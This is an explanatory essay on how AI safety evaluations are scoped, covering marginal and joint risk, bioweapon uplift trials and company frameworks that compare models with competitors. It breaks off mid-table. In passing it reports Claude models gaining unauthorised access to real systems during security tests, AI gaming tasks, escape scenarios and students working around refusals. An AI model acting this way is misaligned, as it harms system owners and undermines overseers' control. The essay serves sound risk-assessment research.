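# The scope of AI safety evaluations: risks from one developer's products and risks from the wider system

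## What a safety evaluation covers and leaves out

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model, or something built on one, could cause harm. Evaluators usually give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some examine the developer's safety procedures. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

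When staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it scored better on a set of tests, according to the company's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Whoever built those tests had to decide which harms to look for and under what conditions. Such decisions set the evaluation's *scope*, meaning the products, hazards, period and conditions it covers, and so limit what anyone can conclude from the result.

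Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Mallen still finds some results quite meaningful, such as the fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems game a task, they do not do so to pursue a distant goal. That finding is useful partly because it is limited to current systems and a single motive.

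*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, argues that an evaluation should test one specified claim, and rejects the search for a safety score that covers the whole model. Its example is the claim that a model's forecasts of pedestrians' positions three seconds ahead are well calibrated on city routes held back from training. This wording makes it clear that the claim does not cover country roads, whereas "the model is safe" does not show its limits.

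### Hazard, risk and certification

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. *Risk* adds to the hazard a probability and a severity. That is the usual sense in safety engineering, and it is the one that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt from an international safety standard. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines it as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. To compute it, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would do, and adds up the products:

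risk = Σ (probability of outcome × harm of outcome)

Under this definition, a model's risk level changes when the data, the computing resources or the conditions of use change, even if the model stays the same.

Older industries state their risk limits with a unit and a period. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation guidance limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly set limits by capability instead, requiring certain safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. Capability is a proxy for risk, and it leaves out much that affects harm, including who the attackers are and what defences they face. A model that stays below a capability threshold therefore hasn't had its risk measured in the engineer's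 sense.

*Certification* is a reviewer's formal statement that a product or company meets a stated standard. Its value depends on the standard, which may have little to do with harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, provides for a roughly yearly outside review. That review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not the outcomes, so a company could pass it with a dangerous model.

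Reviews that assess the substance of a developer's claims are also limited in scope. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, examined one section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The section rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as "very low", and METR judged that the report did not adequately support this rating. The rating could still be correct, and METR's judgment does not cover the sections on weapons or sabotage.

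### Model, system, company, industry

The *unit of assessment* is the thing being evaluated. In most AI tests, it is the *model*, the trained network itself. The hazards visible at this level are those in the model's answers. For example, an ordinary question-and-answer test can catch a model giving a harmful dose when a user asks for the right dose of a drug.

A *system* is the model together with its search tools, memory, filters and user interface. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared outputs under different forms of access and found that they changed depending on whether web search was available. Benchmarks often test the model through a programming interface that ordinary users do not use. A safety mechanism may work reliably there but unevenly in the product people use, and testers who use only the programming interface cannot detect the difference.

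Some hazards come from how a company runs its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example. For eleven months, contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models ran without the filters against bioweapons requests. Tests of the model alone would have missed this, because the fault lay in the company's operations. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report, which covers the company as a whole. The first report in the series, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, likewise covers the company's safeguards and all its models, including those it runs only internally. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with each release concentrate on the new model.

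The widest unit is the *industry*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An inspection of any single developer could miss this hazard, though the argument is self-serving for a company that does not wish to pause.

Widening an evaluation has drawbacks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance, and called the result "a mess". The boundaries between the things being evaluated are also hard to draw. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers reuse and adapt one another's models across many products, and that there is no standard way to list what such a product depends on. Hazards that arise where these parts meet can then go unexamined because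 each party assumes they are someone else's responsibility.

### Attributable risk and the world without the product

How much of the danger belongs to the product under test? The *attributable risk* is a difference between two worlds:

attributable risk = expected harm with the product − expected harm without it

Nobody can observe the world both with and without an AI system, so at least one side of the comparison is always an estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which analysts first estimate each step of a scenario, such as a cyberattack, without language models, using past frequencies, case studies and expert judgment. They then estimate the same scenario with the models and take the difference. The method fits less well when the scenario is an AI system escaping human control, because that scenario has no history without AI. A baseline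 of zero would be right only if no other developer's system could escape either.

"Without the product" is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether the comparison world should contain today's AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. The estimated risk of the same product can differ depending on the answer. In company safety policies, the comparison world is called the *baseline*, and the risk a product adds to it is the *marginal risk*. *Absolute risk* is the total expected harm, whatever other products exist. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, without modern AI models, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes those already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The choice of baseline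 matters most when companies compare themselves with competitors.

A hypothetical example shows that the result depends heavily on what is compared. Two developers have one model each, A and B. Only one disaster is possible, and its size is fixed, so its yearly probability can stand in for expected harm.

| World | Yearly chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 2% |
| A alone | 3% |
| B alone | 3% |
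| Both models | 7% |

Each developer tests its own model against the world with neither and finds one added percentage point. Both tests are correct. A regulator who adds up the two findings will expect a total of 4%, yet the chance with both models is 7%, so together they have added five points. Perhaps A is good at finding flaws in software and B at exploiting them, and the disaster is far easier with both skills. The part that neither solo test finds is

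7 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 3 points

These three points come from a *joint hazard*, one that arises only when several products or actors combine. Two points come from an *independent hazard*, which would exist at the same level if nobody had built either model. The remaining two are the single points that A and B each add alone. (The joint part is no trick of adding percentages: if the models were unconnected causes, the chance with both would come to just under 4%.)

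If B is already on the market when A's developer begins its test, the developer compares 7% with 3% and finds that A adds four points. Previously it added one, although A itself is unchanged. B's developer would also find four by the same reasoning. The two figures sum to eight, three more than the models actually add, because both include the whole joint part. Subtraction alone cannot divide that part between its causes, a problem that bank supervisors have also faced.

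Overlapping causes can also make the risk look too small. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the disaster. The total chance is then 99.2%. If any one developer stopped, it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. That figure correctly describes the effect of one developer stopping, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the situation is acceptable, which is the post's complaint.

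*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that interactions between AI systems can produce risks that are hard to predict by studying each system alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists assessing parts separately as one way evaluation fails when the behaviour that matters comes from their combination. Both arguments are based on how such systems work, and neither establishes how much risk comes from these interactions in practice.

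The joint hazard would be hard to measure in any case. Where historical data are limited, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as precise probabilities. All four worlds in the table would fall into the same band, from 1% to 10%, so the estimates would not show the joint hazard.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk", and harm to outsiders

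A *systemic hazard* is a joint or independent hazard that affects a whole industry or society. Economists use "systemic risk" in a similar way in banking, to mean trouble that spreads from one institution to the next, or strikes many at once, until the whole system stops working. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term for serious risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The effects of these risks may reach all of society, but the cause lies in the individual model.

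*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) applies the European sense of "systemic risk" in its "Systemic Risk Index", which scores each model using tests of that model. In the invented example, such an index could at best record one point for A and one for B. It would omit the three joint points, which a reader who understood the term in the banker's sense would expect it to include.

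An *externality* is a harm that falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The term classifies a harm by who suffers it, whereas "joint" classifies it by what causes it, so a single model can produce an externality on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the test. A developer has a weaker commercial reason to look for harm that falls on others, so it matters whether an evaluation's scope includes them. Anthropic claimed in its February report that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but the company was judging its own harm to others.

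### The choices every scope makes

Every evaluation involves at least six choices, even if nobody writes them down. Anthropic has written down most of its own in the scope clause of its policy and the opening of its February report.

| Choice | What it settles | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What is under review | The company's models and actions: all public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered |
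| Hazards | Which sources of harm count | Known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Severity floor | How bad a harm must be to count | Catastrophic only, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
| Baseline | The comparison world | Other developers' systems; also an industry in which every developer resembles Anthropic |
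| Period | The dates the result covers | The position on a coverage date at most 30 days before publication, with a new report every three to six months |
| Exclusions | What stays out by decision | Lesser harms, which other company policies and research address |

Anthropic calls the risk measured against the table's second baseline "absolute", but it is the risk in an imagined industry where every developer has Anthropic's models and practices. The real industry includes developers with weaker safeguards, so its total risk could be higher.

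In a report on company safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as most valuable for severe risks where a new model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. This is reasonable, since a developer can do little about dangers it does not affect. But an evaluation limited to such risks leaves out independent hazards, however grave, because the model does not add to them. It may also leave out joint hazards, which the model creates in combination with other systems, if the developer checks for added risk by testing its model alone.

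Exclusions can be very short. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models, no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state had compromised. Until then the footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic announced the change, so a careful reader could take account of it. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI assessments often do not document the assumptions they depend on, which makes it impossible to check how far their safety claims extend.

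Evaluations also leave things out because time is short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR, citing SecureBio's own disclosure, reports that the group reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days.

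## Biology trials that measure the risk added by one model

An *uplift trial* makes the same comparison as attributable risk, with the product and without it, but on a small scale. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the AI model, set both groups the same task and compare how they do. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in skill and everything else that matters, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably the model's effect. This effect, called the *uplift*, is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

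The best-known trials concern biology, because developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Test questions cannot show whether it would. METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

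### Trials of planning on paper

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists, all with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.25 points higher than students without it.

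Neither gap was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it. OpenAI used a stricter test because it had made many comparisons, and it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. It also warns against relying on significance tests at all, because they are usually designed to keep false alarms rare, while in safety testing a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. A non-significant result from a small trial is therefore only weak evidence that a model adds little risk.

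The biologists' larger gain is hard to interpret because they used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a smaller trial for Claude Opus 4. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63% (each ±13 points), though every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic expressed the uplift as a ratio, 2.53×. In its threat analysis, it had treated a ratio of up to 2.8× as acceptable and one of 5× or more as a significant additional risk. The result was below the 2.8× threshold, but close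 enough that Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter protections.

The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the Claude group would have given a ratio of only 4×, below the upper threshold. Anthropic's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference in scores, since the difference could not exceed 0.75. Because a ratio depends on how well people do unaided, the same threshold is harder to reach on easier tasks and can become impossible.

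### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical work instead of plans. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked on five tasks without human guidance. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of the three central tasks as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

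Four of the 77 people with models completed the three tasks, as did five of the 76 without. Trial statisticians use "risk" for the share of people who have the outcome, so here it means the completion rate, not expected harm.

risk difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

risk ratio = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79

Taken literally, the ratio means that access to the models made completion about a fifth less likely, but the comparison depends on nine people. If two more participants in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the trial would have seemed to show that the models helped.

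The 95% confidence interval shows how fragile this result is. It is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. Hong and colleagues give an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio, so the models could have cut completions to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. For the risk difference, Newcombe's method, a standard formula for small counts, gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better.

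The interval rules out a fivefold increase in completion for novices like these, given those models and eight weeks to work. A doubling is still consistent with the data, so the trial does not prove that the models made no difference.

The trial was also less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a true doubling of the odds (completions divided by non-completions) would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time.

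Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. The model group had higher success rates than the internet group on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the model group's success on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend. That seems fair, but researchers who choose an analysis after seeing results have more freedom to find a pattern, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight than one from a preregistered analysis.

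An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. It was also too small to produce a significant result.

### Newer models and other tasks

The measured effects are much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This wording slightly overstates the effect, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with language models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The whole interval is well above 1, whereas the laboratory trial's interval for its main outcome extended far below 1 as well as above it.

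The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two results and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Many readers of the laboratory trial explained its result in a similar way, saying that the novices lacked manual and observational skills that no text can teach.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicate that explanation. They reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with a purely computational choice. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Up to 41% of those with a workable approach therefore managed the hands-on part, though some of the others might have failed there anyway.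 The models had given bad advice on a step where they should have been most useful, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The researchers expect that a repeat with newer models could find more uplift.

Newer models produce better plans. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people in a virology planning trial scored an average of 0.27 without a model and 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The average score with Mythos Preview was about 2.5 times the control group's, almost exactly the ratio for Opus 4 in 2025. The two trials used different tasks, so the matching ratios don't show that nothing changed.

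Amazon's trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, is the largest of these, and its result for biology was more reassuring. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with a little relevant training to write attack plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One group used a search engine and another used an unreleased model. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, which shows whether the model can improve existing plans as well as help people write new ones. Graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

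Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. The measure had to meet these conditions for both new and revised plans. No biology measure met them, but at least one radiological measure did. Amazon then added safeguards and found in a retest that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

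A rule with so many conditions makes false alarms rare but missed effects more likely, whereas OpenAI had recommended the opposite priority. The biology result therefore means only that no effect met this strict standard. The trial does clearly show that knowledge and uplift are different. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better for 19% of the biology plans, enough to pass that part of the framework, yet the plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine.

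### From uplift to expected harm

None of these outcomes is a harm. In the same system card that reported the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how measured uplift translates into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Any such model needs at least the following quantities:

added harm = H × (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀)

H is the average harm of a successful attack, N is the number of attempts in a year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the worlds with and without the product. An uplift trial gives evidence about the ratio of p₁ to p₀, for people like its participants and for the steps it tested. Estimates of H, N and the absolute values of p have to come from other sources.

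In a hypothetical case, a trial finds that a model multiplies the chance of success by 2.5. Without the model, there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success.

| Assumption | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 0.10% | 0.010 | – |
| Every attacker gets the model's help | 10 | 0.25% | 0.025 | 0.015 |
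| Safeguards deny help to 80% of attackers | 10 | 0.13% | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Every attacker gets help, and the model draws in as many again | 20 | 0.25% | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The added risk in the last row is about thirteen times that in the row above, although the trial result is the same in both. Researchers can't use a trial to tell the two cases apart because they decide how many people take part, so the data wouldn't show whether a model leads more people to try.

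Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare and that the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. If models supply some of the expertise, more of them might attempt an attack. However, OpenAI found in its 2024 study that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected. The company reasoned that, since bioterrorism had remained rare, access to laboratories or expertise was probably a tighter constraint than access to information.

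Attackers may also differ from the participants. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, who received hourly pay and could not study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might persist longer and might already be a biologist. According to the review of AI and biosecurity, specialists are likely to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, none of which can be measured in a trial of novices.

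A trial also leaves out some obstacles to building a weapon. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, describes a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that all seven work is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. That is correct, but if a model made one step certain, the overall chance would double to about 1.6%. If nothing else changed, the expected harm would double too. For a catastrophe, doubling even a low chance can matter a great deal.

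If a model multiplies the chance of success on the tested steps by 2.5, it also multiplies the chance of completing the whole chain by 2.5, provided that the steps are independent and the model doesn't affect the untested ones. The number of additional successes still depends on how hard the untested steps are. If one of them is practically impossible for the attacker, the model adds almost no successes, even if the trial found a large effect.

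Forecasters seem to expect the risk of harm to rise by much less than the effect measured in a trial. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial that found an uplift of 5×, and associated it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is expert opinion that nobody has the data to check, but it suggests that it would be a mistake to treat a trial's ratio as a ratio of harm.

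Anthropic's trial and the laboratory trial both used models with their safeguards removed, which is sensible when the aim is to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The results therefore apply only to the model without safeguards. To estimate the risk of the product on sale, a developer also needs to know how often the safeguards would stop a real attacker, which requires a different kind of test.

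### What the control group decides

The control group represents the world without the product, so whoever chooses the group's tools sets the baseline. Anthropic explains its choice on practical grounds, saying that a model's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative, "in this case, the internet".

The uplift measured for Opus 4 depends on the control it is compared with, even if the plans people write with Opus 4 are equally good in each case. Compared with the internet, its uplift was 2.53×. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53× in an earlier round under the updated grading rubric. If the two rounds are comparable, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 3.7 was only 2.53 ÷ 1.53, or about 1.65×. If a rival's model of the same strength had been freely available, using it as the control would have given a ratio of about 1, meaning no uplift.

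Using an older model as the control is especially misleading when a developer does it repeatedly, because small gains compound. Three successive improvements of 1.65× would each fall below Anthropic's 2.8× threshold but together amount to about 4.5×.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a comparison with rivals can matter. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Answering questions alone, it scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. It ranked first among the 13 models that Reflection AI tested, but the runner-up scored 60.7%. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", a rating for models that do not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This rating may help readers judge whether Beam adds to what attackers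 can already download, but not whether the downloadable models, taken together, are dangerous.

The internet baseline also changes over time. Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls to block every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines, to create their control group. OpenAI disqualified anyone in its control group who used generative AI. These groups represented a pre-AI baseline, which is good for measuring what modern AI models have changed but poor for describing what an attacker would do today if one product disappeared. That attacker would probably turn to another model. Anthropic's own standard is to compare against the most easily accessible alternative, which for many people would now be a competitor's chatbot. Some company policies also make that comparison.

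Neither choice is wrong, but a trial result is incomplete unless it identifies the control group. For example, "2.5 times better" should be reported as "2.5 times better than people with the internet and no AI".

### Several models, and later ones

Participants in the laboratory trial could use any model from three companies and switch between them freely. The trial's risk ratio therefore describes access to the leading models of mid-2025 as a group, and no developer can work out its own share from it. This is an advantage for a government worried about the overall effect of AI on novices. The ratio still does not give total risk, because models from other companies were blocked and the trial could not measure how many attackers there are.

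A trial that gives people a single model has the opposite weakness, because it cannot show what they might do with two models that are each strong where the other is weak. Researchers have studied this kind of misuse by other means. In principle, a larger trial could measure the effect of the combination by comparing four groups, with neither model, with A, with B and with both, like the four worlds in the hypothetical example of the two developers. But to estimate the joint part as precisely as a two-group trial estimates a single difference, researchers would need roughly four times as many people. Scaling up the 2025 trial in this way would take more than 600 novices, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks, and that trial was already too small for the question it was designed to answer.

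Any result also becomes outdated as developers release new models, users learn to ask better questions, and software companies build tools on top of the models. The review of AI and biosecurity notes that such tools can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can even provide help that the model's own restrictions would have blocked. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The available models changed even during their trial, as participants in the model group gained access to GPT-5 on the 28th day and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th.

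## Company policies that weigh a model against its competitors

AI companies' safety policies can also involve choosing what to compare a model against, as uplift trials do when they choose a control group. These policies, often called safety frameworks, set out which dangers a company tests for and which protections it applies once a model becomes capable enough. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

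Some companies compare their models with competitors' models to decide which hazards their framework covers. Some also use the comparison to decide how strong their safeguards must be, which is more controversial because it can let a company weaken its protections when a rival's are weak.

### Which hazards a company tracks

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the risks that the company prepares for: they should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. On this basis, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Five other areas, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, are "research categories", for which OpenAI is still developing tests. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models' behaviour and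 limits on political campaigning.

The "net new" criterion brings in marginal risk. If people could do the same harm just as easily without the AI capability, the risk is not new, so the criterion excludes independent hazards. Another criterion requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which excludes harm that builds up slowly and that society could still reverse. OpenAI also excludes hazards that nobody knows how to measure, which probably include many joint hazards. It has a practical reason for this, since it cannot tie a safeguard to a test result without a test.

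A policy that tracks "new" dangers also needs a baseline date for deciding which dangers are new. A company that uses a fixed year will keep tracking a danger after its rivals' models have made it common, while one that uses last month can stop as soon as a rival's model poses the same danger.

Meta's test is stricter. In the framework it published in February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Meta calls this "uniquely enabling" the scenario. Suppose that two companies each have a model that would let an attacker carry out the scenario. If either model disappeared, the attacker would use the other, so neither is uniquely enabling, even though the attack would be impossible if neither existed. The first dangerous model can therefore meet the test, but once a second exists, neither does. Williams and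 colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have developed cancer even without exposure at that owner's mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, and Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims.

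Microsoft and Amazon use softer wording. Microsoft considers a model's uplift over currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, and gives internet search as its example. Existing tools could include other companies' models, but Amazon's uplift trial used a search engine as the control.

### Letting safeguards follow a rival's

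Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

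Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but wrote that it could adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

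The September condition is easier to defend because it concerns protection against theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is already available with less protection. However, Google DeepMind also kept a broader statement that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, which could support wider exceptions later.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

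OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new processes, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. These processes could coexist with the 2025 clause, which concerns how strong the safeguards must be, because a review can apply whatever standard is in force. In practice, though, OpenAI was tightening its rules. It reported pausing training and holding back models when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

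### When one company's restraint changes little

The argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a company that keeps its own safeguards spends time and money without making anyone safer. Anthropic gave this reason in its 2025 policy, writing that the increase in risk attributable to the company would be small. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear falling behind less careful rivals, although no company gives this reason in its framework.

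For misuse, the argument works only if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers and two equally capable models, only one of which has safeguards. If all 100 would switch to the unguarded model, the safeguards stop nobody. But if 30 of them have never heard of that model or cannot get it running, the safeguards keep those 30 from getting help, and removing the safeguards would raise the number of attackers with help from 70 to 100. An open-weight model can be especially hard to switch to, since the user may have to supply the computers to run it.

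The models must also be no more useful to an attacker together than separately. If they have different strengths, an attacker who already uses the rival's model may gain a great deal when a second model loses its safeguards.

Some harms do not involve substitution. Users who get bad medical advice from a chatbot, or whose mental illness it worsens, were not looking for the least safe model. The harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a company with many users does real damage by lowering its standards to those of a small competitor.

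Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues consider two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A developer that makes its own model safe therefore removes almost half the risk, even if the other developer does not. The case for restraint may be stronger than this, because escaped models could exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. OpenAI's clause applies to all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where the substitution argument looks weakest.

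Even where the argument is sound, a company needs to know a lot about its rival to use it. It must judge whether the rival's model is as capable as it seems, which companies find difficult even with their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Public information about the rival's model may be incomplete or exaggerated. The company must also judge the rival's safeguards, some of which outsiders can't see.

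These errors do not cancel out, because a company that underrates its rival's model or overrates the rival's safeguards keeps its own protections and loses some money, while the opposite mistake leads it to lower its protections and increases the risk. Companies also have a commercial reason to believe whatever lets them spend less. They can reduce the uncertainty by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but no company explains in its framework how it would make the comparison.

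Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than such a developer limits how far its safeguards could fall. But even if every other company made and kept that promise, they could all end up only slightly more protective than the careless developer, which would then in effect have set the industry's safety level.

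Under a principle used in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art, which prevents standards from falling. The AI clauses instead compare a model with a rival that has weaker safeguards, so a developer could use the comparison to justify weakening its own.

### How five increases of 10% become 61%

Suppose that a company accepts small increases in risk, and that it measures each one correctly. Five models come out one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk already present. Setting the original risk at 100, the total after the fifth release is

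100 × 1.1⁵ = 161

| Release | Total risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
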